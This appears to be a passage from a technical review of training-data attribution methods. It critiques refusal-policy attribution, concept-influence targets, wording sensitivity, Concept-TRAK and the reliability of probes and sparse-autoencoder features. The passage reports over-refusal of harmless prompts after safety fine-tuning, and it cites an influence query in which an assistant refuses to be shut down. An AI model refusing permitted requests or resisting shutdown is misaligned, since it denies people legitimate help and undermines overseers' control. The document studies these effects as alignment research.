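Y is a token-likelihood target, so this concept method still depends on the probability of a particular phrase, which covers about 88% of the model's refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used a similar shortcut to avoid generating full replies, but with a set of refusal tokens chosen for each model family. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of many phrases, including "I'm not able" and "It is not ethical".

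The 2024 study also used log-odds, log[p/(1−p)], whereas Habibi and colleagues use log p. If the probability of "I can't" rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the log-odds rise by 4.6 but the log-probability by only 0.7. If it rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸, both rise by 9.2, although the model almost never says "I can't" at either probability. A regression on log-probabilities can therefore mainly fit differences that hardly affect behaviour.

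### From a training pair to a change in the weights

To score a training pair, Habibi and colleagues take one gradient step on it and run the model on all the evaluation prompts again. The features change by ΔX and the log-probabilities by ΔY. Writing U for XᵀX + λI, the solution above says that UW = XᵀY. To a first approximation, the changes on the two sides are

ΔU W + U ΔW = ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY

where ΔU = ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX. Solving for ΔW gives

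ΔW = U⁻¹(ΔXᵀY − ΔU W + XᵀΔY)

The first two terms inside the brackets are the feature pathway, and the last is the refusal pathway. The pair's overall score is ⟨ΔW, W⟩, which multiplies each weight's change by the weight itself and sums the products.

U is a 75 × 75 matrix, so it is easy to invert. But U describes the regression, and the method does not correct for the curvature of the language model's own loss. Most of the compute goes into measuring ΔX and ΔY. With 200 training pairs and 5,000 evaluation prompts, the model has to process about a million prompts.

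Within the target, the regression weights adjust while the SAE's encoder stays fixed. The calculation also assumes that any feature inactive on a prompt before the gradient step stays inactive after it, so a training pair gets no credit for switching a feature on.

Rearranging the formula shows what the target measures:

ΔW = U⁻¹[ΔXᵀ(Y − XW) + Xᵀ(ΔY − ΔX W)]

Y − XW is the policy's prediction error, so an inaccurate policy directly distorts the attribution. The other term contains the change in refusal beyond what the old weights would predict from the change in features. If a training pair increases refusal by exactly the amount those weights predict, this term is zero. An attribution to W therefore measures change in the relationship between features and refusal, which can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes.

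### An example with one feature

Suppose the policy has one feature, whose values on two evaluation prompts are 1 and 2. The log-probabilities of "I can't" on those prompts are −8 and −6, and λ is 5. Then U = 1² + 2² + 5 = 10 and XᵀY = 1 × (−8) + 2 × (−6) = −20, so W = −2.

Training on pair A raises the feature on the second prompt by 0.5 and the log-probability by 1. ΔU is 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the feature pathway contributes [0.5 × (−6) − 2 × (−2)]/10 = 0.1. The refusal pathway contributes 2 × 1/10 = 0.2. Together they raise the weight from −2 to −1.7. Pair B raises the log-probability by the same amount but lowers the feature by 0.5.

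| Training pair | Feature pathway | Refusal pathway | ΔW | Score ΔW × W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| B | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

Both pairs make the model equally more likely to refuse the second prompt, but A changes the policy three times as much.

Both scores are negative, even though both pairs move the weight towards refusal. The score is positive only when the weights move further in their existing direction, and here the weight started out negative. On the mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, 50 of the 75 real weights are negative. The score therefore measures how much a pair reinforces the existing policy, not whether it makes the model refuse more. The changes in individual weights are easier to interpret, because a positive change always raises the predicted refusal on prompts where the feature is active.

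### How well the policy predicts refusals

Habibi and colleagues fitted a separate policy to each of three sets of prompts and tested it on a held-out fifth of each set. A judge model had labelled the model's full replies as refusals or compliance.

| Evaluation prompts | Always guessing the more common outcome | Symbolic policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, half harmful and half harmless | 68.0% | 69.6% |
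| 5,326 harmful | 62.6% | 67.3% |
| 3,986 harmful, half of them refused | 50.0% | 63.9% |

The policy is clearly better than guessing on the balanced set. On the mixed set, its advantage is 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points for 1,000 test prompts.

A much simpler rule, predicting refusal for every harmful prompt and for no harmless ones, would do better on the mixed set. It would be right about 81% of the time, because the model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.2% of the harmless ones. The features are probably not the main weakness, since the researchers selected them for how well they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

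The refusal measure is a more likely one. Even without the regression, the log-probability of "I can't" ranks a refused prompt above an accepted one only 76.4% of the time. Its size also differs between experiments without explanation. The policies predict refusal when the estimated log-probability exceeds a threshold between −26 and −28, and −28 corresponds to a probability of less than one in a trillion. Habibi and colleagues say the log-probabilities are low even for prompts the model refuses, but in their retraining experiment the same model gives "I can't" an average probability of 0.63 on harmful prompts. The two experiments seem to have measured different quantities.

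The weights are also hard to interpret because the regression has no intercept, the constant term that normally sets the average prediction. Feature activations are never negative, so a prediction near −28 requires negative weights. A feature equally active on every prompt would get a negative weight even though it contained no information about refusal.

This matters for the paper's main claim, that the policy exposes gaps in the model's safety training. When asked for a story that portrays people with a genetic mutation as inferior, the model complied. A feature for discrimination was strongly active on the prompt, but its weight of −2.58 lowered the predicted log-probability by about 6. The paper concludes that the model recognises this kind of harm but has not learned to refuse it.

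Separate evidence supports this conclusion for feature 2286, which is active on requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. The model refused only 32.0% of the 50 prompts that activated the feature most, against a baseline of 42.9%. But the feature with the largest positive weight on the mixed set is more active on prompts that the model answers, and the researchers regard its weight as an artefact of the regression.

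Feature 1636 is active on requests for conspiracy stories, such as Holocaust denial, and on unrelated requests to extract subject lines from company emails. Both uses share one weight, so a change in that weight cannot show which use the training affected. Habibi and colleagues attribute the negative weight to the email requests, which the model does not refuse. However, the weight is −1.90 on the larger harmful-only set and −1.85 on the mixed set, so harmless emails are unlikely to be the main cause.

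### What the 200 training pairs changed

The training data consisted of 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The refusals came from Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues' dataset for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), in which GPT-3.5-turbo wrote safe responses to requests people designed to provoke harmful responses. Habibi and colleagues added "I can't provide this." to the start of every refusal, to match the words whose probability they were measuring.

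Both kinds of pair moved the weight of feature 2286 towards refusal, but the refusals moved it more. The two kinds changed the feature's activation by similar amounts, so the difference came from the refusal pathway. The paper interprets this as a sign that harmful and harmless pairs change the policy by different mechanisms. But every refusal began with the phrase whose probability was measured, so the refusals would be expected to have a larger effect on it.

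Many pairs also affected features that had little to do with their subject. One pair contained a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. Compared with the other pairs, its most unusual effect was to raise the weight of a feature for violent scenes by 0.298. It also raised the weight of the feature for religious and ethnic groups by 0.532, and of one for trivia and everyday queries by 0.944.

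Whether a pair's main effect falls on the wrong feature depends on how one ranks the effects. The paper's clearest example of a misdirected pair is a refusal to answer a crude sexual question, which raised the weight of a feature for ordinary information requests by 2.374. Ranked by how unusual it was, as in the warthog case, this effect was only 0.457 standard deviations above the average for all 200 pairs, so most pairs evidently move this weight a great deal. The size of the change is also a concern, because the derivation assumes small changes and no weight in the three main policies exceeds 5.3 in either direction.

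The results also depend on the evaluation prompts. The scores ranked the training pairs similarly on the two large sets of harmful prompts, with a correlation of 0.862, but those sets share many prompts. On smaller samples of 2,000, the gap between the average scores of refusals and helpful answers ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so even its sign depended on the sample.

Adding benign examples is an alternative to deleting a pair that has unwanted side effects. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces excessive refusals back to harmless cues in harmful training prompts and adds benign examples that contain the same cues. In a test with Llama 2, 248 such examples kept refusals of harmless requests much lower than about 22,000 general-purpose examples did. For the warthog pair, this might mean adding a harmless request for a story about a warthog.

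### Retraining without the flagged pairs

Habibi and colleagues tried two ways of selecting pairs to remove, one of which was an automatic filter based on the overall score. The filter removed 86 pairs, 47 refusals and 39 helpful answers. It treated a positive score as movement towards refusal, which the score does not measure.

In the other method, two of the researchers reviewed refusals with unexpected scores by looking at the ten features each refusal affected most. They flagged a pair if none of these features was both relevant to the request and moved in the right direction. They removed 34 of the 48 pairs that both had reviewed, although their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's κ = 0.57).

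A judge model then graded the first 30 tokens of each retrained model's replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| 114 pairs left by the automatic filter | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| 166 pairs left by human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

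Human review therefore improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, or nine of 200 prompts, over training on all the pairs. The original model was still slightly more accurate, though it refused far fewer harmful requests.

All of the improvement came from refusing fewer harmless prompts, and removing refusals at random might have done the same. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained with 2,000 safety examples, the largest number they tried, responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of a set of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. In the retraining experiment, the ratio of refusals to helpful answers was 1 in the full dataset, 0.87 in the automatically filtered one, and 0.66 in the human-reviewed one. The lower this ratio was, the fewer harmless prompts the retrained model refused.

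The added phrase is another possible explanation, because when Habibi and colleagues removed 34 refusals, they also removed 34 copies of "I can't provide this." Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples from the same safety dataset. When each refusal opened with a refusal statement, the model answered 39% of one set of harmless but alarming-looking questions. It answered 71% when the refusals contained just the explanation, and 44% when every explanation opened with "Thank you for asking!" A fixed opening can therefore cause excessive refusal even when its words are harmless.

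Another test graded the models on all 5,000 mixed prompts by the probability they gave to "I can't". Human review improved accuracy on this test from 84.3% to 86.7%, but the average probability of refusing a harmful prompt fell from 98.3% to 94.2%. This test is also sensitive to the added phrase, because it measures the probability of the phrase's opening words.

Habibi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They used one random seed, selected pairs using prompts that overlapped with the evaluation prompts, and did not run a matched random removal. The most useful control would be to remove 34 refusals at random, several times. A second control would be to remove pairs ranked by their average ΔY, which the method already measures. If that worked equally well, the 75 features would not have improved the choice of training data.

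## How far the results are independent of wording

The refusal policy's scores still depended on the phrase "I can't", even though the policy was built from concept features. Concept targets are supposed to make attributions depend less on the exact words of a reply.

Kowal and colleagues argue for concept targets because a trait such as sycophancy can appear in many different replies, and the log-probability of any one reply depends on its grammar, vocabulary and subject as well as on the trait. A concept target uses one direction v for all of these replies, so the calculation starts from the same vector even for two flattering replies with no words in common. The revenge query, where themes of cruelty replaced law and cooking, gave the kind of result we would expect if this argument is right.

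The argument for concept targets works only if token-likelihood targets give too much weight to shared wording and concept targets give it less. The evidence for the first condition is more mixed than is commonly believed, and nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of target directly.

### Do token-likelihood targets favour shared words?

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, fine-tuned a language model on sentences from Wikipedia and tried to trace the facts it had learned back to the sentences that stated them. BM25, a keyword search method that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight, beat every attribution method they tried. On a scale where 100 means the top result is always correct, BM25 scored 77.6, while TracIn, which compares loss gradients,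 scored 62.4 at best.

This is weak evidence that gradients favour shared words, because a method that only matched words would have done about as well as BM25. Keyword search had an advantage here, since a sentence that states a fact usually contains the same names as a question about it. The model had also seen many of the facts in pretraining. Once a model predicts a text well, the gradient of its loss is close to zero and gives little information about where the knowledge came from.

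Akyürek and colleagues therefore ran a second test with invented facts. Each entity had four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and each relation had several phrasings. TracIn's top result was now always correct, and 99.5% of its top ten were correct, compared with 52.0% for BM25. Gradients can apparently connect a fact to training examples when keyword search does poorly. But the score counts any wording of the right fact as correct, so TracIn may still have ranked examples that used the query's own names higher.

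Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, studied a model that decides whether one sentence implies another. They measured the word overlap between the two sentences inside each training example, but Kowal and colleagues cite the work as evidence that influential examples share many words with the test input. For a test pair about a manager and a secretary, the top supporting example was "Because you're having fun", repeated as both sentences. This example shares no words with the test pair but has a similar pattern, in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first. The model may have learned to treat this pattern as a sign of implication.

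If a model has learned a shallow rule, an accurate attribution should return examples of that rule, even if they look uninteresting. A list full of shared words is a mistake only if removing those examples from the training data would leave the behaviour unchanged, which can't be determined by reading the list.

Sindlinger and colleagues came closer to settling the question. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. One construction involved words like "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negation. Among the retrieved sentences that contained the construction, about 70% used the same word as the query. For questions and for reflexives such as "himself", the figure was over 97%. The method therefore strongly favored sentences with the same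 words, though this is partly appropriate for reflexives because the test contrasts "himself" with "herself".

However, influence functions did more than match keywords. BM25 found sentences with the right reflexive pronoun every time, while at most 30% of the top ten results under any influence method contained one. Many of the others were more loosely related, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself".

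The results for facts were less encouraging. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities in a fact, for example Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think these fragments ranked highly because they rescaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a lone name in a short text more weight. Some of the single mentions may have been real causes, since the researchers had also removed single mentions of less common entities to make the model lose the fact.

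### Larger models and newer tests

The preference for shared words may weaken as models grow. Grosse and colleagues compared models of different sizes on the query in which an assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, all of the top 20 sequences shared short strings of tokens with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in the American colonies. For the model with 52 billion weights, the top two sequences had few tokens in common with the query. The first was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer asks why its crew must leave, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

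Influence between languages was also stronger in larger models. But even the large models were very sensitive to word order. A training sequence had substantial influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the completion. If the query asks for the capital of Peru, "the capital of Peru is Lima" could score highly while "Lima is the capital of Peru" scores close to zero.

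Two later comparisons are also evidence against treating loss gradients as a form of word matching. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on fine-tuned models with up to eight billion weights. They measured how accurately one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and no pairing of a gradient method with a lexical one exceeded 65%. They also read examples that gradient methods treated as similar and found that these often had the same structure or kind of answer but few keywords in common. BM25 was more easily misled by repeated prompt templates.

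To make keywords less helpful in a fact-tracing test, *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaced entities in the supporting evidence with related but incorrect ones, such as Microsoft with Google. In Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the directions of gradients recovered 62.6% of the relevant evidence in the top 50 results, while BM25 keyword search recovered 31.3%. Comparing gradients without first rescaling them to equal length recovered only 22.6%, so the treatment of gradient length can matter as much as the choice between gradients and keywords.

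Most of these studies rely on retrieval tests or close reading, and Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the pretraining data. Together, the studies suggest that token-likelihood targets are sensitive to wording, to a degree that depends on the model, the task and the details of the calculation. Results from a model with a few hundred million weights are a poor guide to how strong the effect will be in a much larger one.

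### How wording gets back into a concept target

Kowal and colleagues point out that the query text affects their score only through J(x), the table that links activations to weights, but this effect can still be large. In the single-layer case described earlier, a document's influence is its push towards the concept multiplied by how similar its input is to the query's. Changing the target does not change that similarity. In the lowest layers, the inputs depend mostly on the tokens themselves, so the similarity tends to be large wherever the two texts use the same word.

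Suppose the direction v represents cruelty perfectly. Document A is slightly cruel and uses much the same words as the query, so its input similarity is 0.8 and its push towards cruelty is 0.3. Document B is very cruel but uses other words, so its values are 0.2 and 0.9. Document A scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and document B scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The crueler document ranks lower even though v is perfect.

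Some of that similarity is legitimate, because training on one text transfers more to texts that the network processes similarly, and the formula is supposed to capture this transfer. As a result, a concept target cannot make the ranking independent of the query's wording.

Grosse and colleagues found that the most abstract patterns of influence were mostly in the middle layers, while those in the upper and lower layers were more closely tied to the tokens. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that Concept Influence does better partly because it leaves out the last layers. Concept Influence still includes the lower layers, so the fairest comparison would restrict both kinds of target to the middle layers.

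The direction also comes from particular texts. A persona vector averages over answers that a model wrote when told to be evil, and these answers may repeat a few stock phrases. A dictionary feature may be active on a single word, as many were in the backdoor experiment.

Activations can be sensitive to style as well. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and tried to find them. They then made the task harder by adding safe refusals of toxic requests, which look like the unsafe examples but have the opposite intent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score of a method that compares activations fell from 0.989 to 0.585, where 1 is perfect. The score of LESS, which compares gradients, fell from 0.627 to 0.372, while that of the safety classifier WildGuard barely changed. Comparing activations was therefore not enough on its own, though the method did not use a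 concept direction, and one that contrasts compliance with refusal might have done better.

### Three claims about rewording

Calling an attribution independent of wording can mean that rewording the query doesn't change the ranking, that rewording a training document doesn't change its score, or that translating either text has little effect. A method could meet one of these criteria but not another.

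| Change | Evidence for token-likelihood targets | Evidence for concept targets |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the query | Han and colleagues deleted single words, and the top examples often changed | None found |
| Reword the training document | Grosse and colleagues reversed the order of key phrases, and influence almost vanished | None found |
| Translate a text | Grosse and colleagues translated queries, and influence carried over better in larger models | None found |

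The deletion test gives some idea of how fragile a ranking can be. Han and colleagues removed the word that counted most strongly against the model's prediction, which should not have changed the prediction. Only a third of the ten most influential training examples stayed in the top ten in the implication task, compared with about three-quarters in a sentiment task. Removing a word of middling importance had a much smaller effect on the implication task. But deleting a word can change a sentence's meaning, so this is not a true paraphrase test.

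Kowal and colleagues found that it made little difference whether they measured a concept on one reply or five. This is the nearest thing to a test of rewording for concept targets, but all the replies came from the same model and scored high for the same trait. The random-token sequences used to trace induction heads avoid dependence on wording, but they can't be used to measure a trait such as cruelty.

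The filter-and-retrain results show that a ranking is useful, but not that it is independent of wording. If most of the harmful documents use a similar tone, a method that detects the tone will find them, and removing them will improve the model. The insecure-code result is the hardest to explain this way, but ordinary influence functions also found some of the harmful code, so finding it does not require a concept target.

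Perfect stability would not be the right goal either, because a document's score should change when rewording changes what the model learns from it. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on stories about villains did not reliably misalign their models, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same material did. Kim and Kim changed how often a model refused harmless questions by changing only the opening words of the refusals it was trained on.

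### A paraphrase test

The missing experiment would need little compute. Researchers could fine-tune a model on one of Kowal and colleagues' half-benign datasets, such as medical advice, and set aside 200 pieces of advice. For each piece, they would write four paraphrases, a translation and a decoy that keeps most of the words but reverses the advice. At the speed Kowal and colleagues reported, scoring all 1,400 texts, including the originals, for one query would take about 27 minutes, not counting time spent on the Hessian.

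None of these texts should be in the training data. Otherwise the model might have memorised the originals, which would give them smaller gradients than their paraphrases and make the scores look more sensitive to wording than they are.

Let s_ij be the score of piece i in wording j, leaving out the decoys. One can split it into an overall average m, a part c_i that belongs to the content and a part e_ij that belongs to the wording:

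s_ij = m + c_i + e_ij

The share of the variation that comes from content is then

R = Var(c) / [Var(c) + Var(e)]

If R is close to 1, wording hardly affects the results. A method that responded only to topic could also get a high R, since paraphrases keep the topic. The decoys would reveal this, because such a method would give a piece of dangerous advice and its safe reversal similar scores, when the scores should be quite different. Computing R separately for paraphrases and translations would distinguish independence from wording within a language from independence across languages.

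The researchers would test the effect of the query's wording by rewording and translating the cruel reply and comparing the rankings. Rankings also differ between training runs with different seeds, so it would be a good result if the rankings from two wordings agreed as closely as those from two such runs.

The whole test should be run on three targets, with the same layers and Hessian for each: the log-probability of the reply, the contrast between misaligned and harmless answers that Paulo and colleagues used, and the concept score. The contrast could make a large difference by itself. Sindlinger and colleagues found that subtracting the influence on an incorrect sentence from the influence on a nearly identical correct one was essential for two of their four constructions.

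Finally, finding out how stable the scores should be requires some retraining. The researchers could train one model on the original harmful advice and others on paraphrased or translated versions, then compare how misaligned the models become. If the paraphrased data causes just as much misalignment but scores much lower, the method is too sensitive to wording.

### Concept-TRAK and the pencil-drawn Pikachu

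Attribution for image generators has a similar problem, with style in place of wording. When Park and colleagues applied ordinary TRAK to a generated pencil drawing of Pikachu, it mostly retrieved other pencil drawings. Their method, Concept-TRAK, retrieved pictures of Pikachu, which are what a company that owns the character would want to find.

The method applies to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Given a noisy picture x_t and a prompt c, the model predicts the noise, ε_θ(x_t; c). To isolate a concept, Park and colleagues compare this with the prediction under a second prompt, c₋, that leaves the concept out:

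g = ε_θ(x_t; c) − ε_θ(x_t; c₋)

For the drawing, c is "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and c₋ is "pencil drawing". The pencil style is common to both, so the subtraction should remove most of it. The concept loss is

L_concept(θ) = E‖sg[ε_θ(x_t; c) + λg] − ε_θ(x_t; c)‖²

where sg marks a quantity that stays constant when one takes the gradient, λ is a scaling factor and E is an average over noisy pictures. The loss falls when the model's prediction moves further in the direction that "Pikachu" adds. Its gradient is

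∇L_concept = −2λ E[J_cᵀg]

where J_c records how the predicted noise responds to each weight. Apart from the sign and scale, this has the same form as J(x)ᵀv in Concept Influence. The difference is that g comes from the model's outputs under two prompts, so Concept-TRAK needs no probe, steering direction or choice of hidden layer. The model also computes a new g for each noisy picture, while v stays fixed.

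Park and colleagues distinguish global from local attribution. Global attribution averages over many generated pictures of a concept, such as dogs, to find the training images from which the model learned about dogs in general. Local attribution starts from the noise that produced one picture, so for a picture of a bulldog-like animal it retrieves mostly bulldogs. The equivalent choice in a language model is between averaging a concept score over many varied replies and measuring it on one reply.

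The two main tests count how many of the top ten training pictures contain the right concept. One uses the coloured shapes described earlier, and the other uses photographs of faces, with training data that contains no smiling men in glasses.

| Test pictures | Concept-TRAK | DAS | D-TRAK | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, familiar combinations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Shapes, withheld combination | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
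| Faces, familiar combinations | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Faces, withheld combination | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

DAS and D-TRAK are other methods that attribute the whole picture. DAS is slightly better than Concept-TRAK on familiar combinations of facial features and much worse on the withheld one. But the withheld tests limit how well a whole-picture method can do, because it gives the same list of training pictures for every concept in the generated picture. With no red triangles in the training data, each picture on the list can be red or triangular but not both, so the average over the two concepts cannot exceed 0.50. For faces, each picture can have at most two of the three features, so the limit is 0.67. DAS reached the limit in both tests. The results therefore show the value of attributing each concept separately, but they are little evidence of how well Concept-TRAK would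 compare with another method that could do the same.

In a further test, the researchers taught a text-to-image model a new word from a few example pictures. They then generated pictures with that word in various settings and tried to find the examples among 100,000 others. In a trial on 48 samples, they added the parts of Concept-TRAK one at a time.

| Version | Share of examples found in the top ten |
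|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.04 |
| With the concept loss | 0.261 |
| With a new loss for the training pictures as well | 0.335 |
| With fixed instead of random noise | 0.564 |
| With gradients rescaled to equal length | 0.955 |

Less than a quarter of the total improvement came with the concept loss. Most of the improvement came from the last two changes, which reduce noise in the gradients and don't involve concepts. The gain from each change may depend on the order in which they were added, but the final score clearly doesn't measure what the concept target contributes.

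The new loss for training pictures also makes the scores harder to interpret. It measures how each picture would steer the model's predictions towards that picture, which is not the loss that trained the model. As with the snake probe, the scores may work well for finding related pictures but not for estimating what would happen if a developer removed them. The test with the new word has a related limitation. The researchers trained only the word's vector, so the example pictures had no effect on the model's weights, which stayed frozen.

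Concept-TRAK depends on wording too, because its two prompts define the concept. Asking for "a yellow cartoon mouse" instead of "Pikachu" would change g and could change the ranking. A similar method for language models could compare next-token predictions with and without an instruction to be cruel. This method would include the late layers that Concept Influence leaves out, but the wording of the instruction would affect the result.

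## What goes wrong when the concept reading is wrong

If the concept reading does not measure what the developer cares about, an influence function that targets it will rank the wrong documents highest, even with exact gradients and an exact Hessian. This can happen in five main ways, and in each, the top-ranked documents may still look plausible.

### The reading tracks a correlate of the concept

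A direction meant to represent cruelty can instead capture vocabulary, as in the worked example with two documents, or anger, because cruel texts are often angrier than kind ones. If it captures anger, attribution will correctly identify the documents that strengthened the model's representation of anger. Better gradients cannot correct this, because the error is in the direction, which is chosen before attribution is calculated.

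The concept reading was probably wrong when Konz and colleagues repeated their snake experiment with sparse probes, which use only a few of a layer's activations. Almost all the pictures at the top and bottom of the new rankings had a honeycomb texture that resembled scales. A probe can detect snakes fairly well from that texture, but a developer who removed these pictures would mostly be removing textures. The researchers had first tried concepts from Broden, a labelled image collection, but gave up because probes trained on it worked poorly on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Those probes may have learned peculiarities of the collection.

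Dictionary features add another source of error because they have to be labeled. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a language model wrote the labels for the features in the refusal policy. Two researchers who checked a sample of 25 gave them an average score of 0.76 out of 1. If a label is wrong, a developer will misunderstand the ranking even when the attribution to the feature is accurate.

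A reading that tracks a correlate instead of the concept does little harm as long as both occur in the same documents. Problems arise when a developer applies the reading to data where one occurs without the other. The dishonesty vector described earlier may be an example. It ordered wrong answers correctly within each subject but gave negative scores to wrong answers about sport, however wrong they were.

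Developers can look for this problem by writing texts that separate the concept from its likely correlates. For cruelty, these might be polite threats and furious complaints that wish nobody harm. If the complaints score higher, the reading is tracking tone. Let k be a direction of length one that represents tone. Subtracting it gives

v′ = v − (vᵀk)k

and movement along k no longer changes the reading. This works only for correlates that somebody has thought of. It also removes part of the concept if the model represents cruelty partly through tone.

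### The reading detects the concept but does not drive behaviour

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction along which the concept changes. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is the strength of cruelty plus some background variation, and the second is that background variation alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves exactly the strength of cruelty, so the best probe is (1, −1). But cruel and kind texts differ, on average, only in the first activation, so the difference between their averages points along (1, 0). If later layers use only the first activation, a training document that lowers the second will raise the probe's score without making the model any crueller.

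Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether real models behave like this. They computed a series of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. A small λ gives a direction suited to detection, like (1, −1) in the example. A very large λ gives the plain difference of averages. The researchers used each direction both to detect truthfulness or sentiment and to steer the model. A stronger push affects more than the concept, so they compared all directions at the same amount of disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

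Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for steering a model was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detecting the concept. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, concept and model, with one model each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The exact best direction for steering was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of averages, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for detection and steering. A difference of averages, such as a persona vector, therefore seems a safer default target than a probe optimised for accuracy. However, they computed their directions from a formula, so the result applies less directly to trained probes like those in the snake and OLMo 3 experiments.

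Dictionary features have the same problem. Researchers often choose a feature because its activation rises and falls with a behaviour, then assume that changing the feature will change the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, from October 2026, tests this assumption on four language models. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey, giving "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked the features by their importance to the answer. Switching off the top feature hardly changed the probability, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403 despite altering the activations only a quarter as much. The researchers selected this example after seeing their results, but the broader tests are consistent with it.

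A feature can predict a model's answer perfectly without affecting it. Suppose two activations always have the same value on ordinary prompts, but the answer depends only on the second. The first predicts the answer just as well, but changing it alone does nothing. Observing more ordinary prompts would not show which activation matters, because the two never differ on them. Training can make them differ, and a concept target that reads the first activation would then credit documents that change it and miss documents that change only the second.

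Gradients can distinguish the two activations. As before, g measures how the log-probability of a reply changes with each activation, so vᵀg estimates the effect of a small push along v. When the October study switched off single features, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while a linear probe did so in only 17–35%. The probe scored below chance partly because it read only the last token, where many of the features were never active, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

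Researchers can also steer or ablate a direction directly, as Goodfire did before ranking OLMo 2's preference data, but the strength of the steering matters. In the October study, the gradient predictions were still good when the steering was as strong as the feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that strength most were off by more than half. A direction that changes behaviour only under very strong steering may therefore be irrelevant to the small shifts that fine-tuning produces.

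Passing a steering test does not validate the ranking either, because the test connects the reading to the behaviour without showing which documents affect the reading. Vetter and colleagues' misalignment features passed such a test but were a poor guide to which web documents cause misalignment.

### Different dictionaries contain different features

An accurate reading can be just one of several that would have worked. In the snake study, ordinary and sparse probes for the same concept at the same layer produced different top-ranked pictures. For the frequency concept, a probe limited to one activation gave the same top pictures as the ordinary probe, while two less restricted probes both gave the same different set.

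The problem is better documented for sparse autoencoders. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compares dictionaries trained on between 5 million and 50 million tokens of activations with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. Each feature is paired with its best counterpart in the reference twice, once using the encoder direction, which detects the feature, and once using the decoder direction, which reconstructs it. A strict match requires both pairings to give the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

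The results for Gemma 2 2B cover two common designs of autoencoder:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same counterpart | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same counterpart | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Even at 50 million tokens, most features had no strict match. Yet the smaller dictionaries often reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so a developer could not have detected the difference from the usual quality measure. The features also differed in meaning. In one pair with a moderate cosine similarity, one feature was for medical words, particularly about cancer, and the other was for mathematical expressions and code.

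These figures may overstate how well independent dictionaries agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that both dictionaries started training from the same random weights. They cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that dictionaries trained on the same data from different seeds learn substantially different features.

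A cosine of 0.7 sounds high, but it leaves room for a different ranking. If v and v′ both have length one and a cosine of 0.7, then v′ = 0.7v + 0.71u, where u is some direction perpendicular to v. Influence is linear in the direction, so

I_v′(z) = 0.7 I_v(z) + 0.71 I_u(z)

The second dictionary gives 0.7 to a document that scores 1 on v and 0 on u, and 0.71 to a document that scores 0 on v and 1 on u. If scores on v and u are unrelated and vary equally across the dataset, the two dictionaries' scores will correlate at only 0.7.

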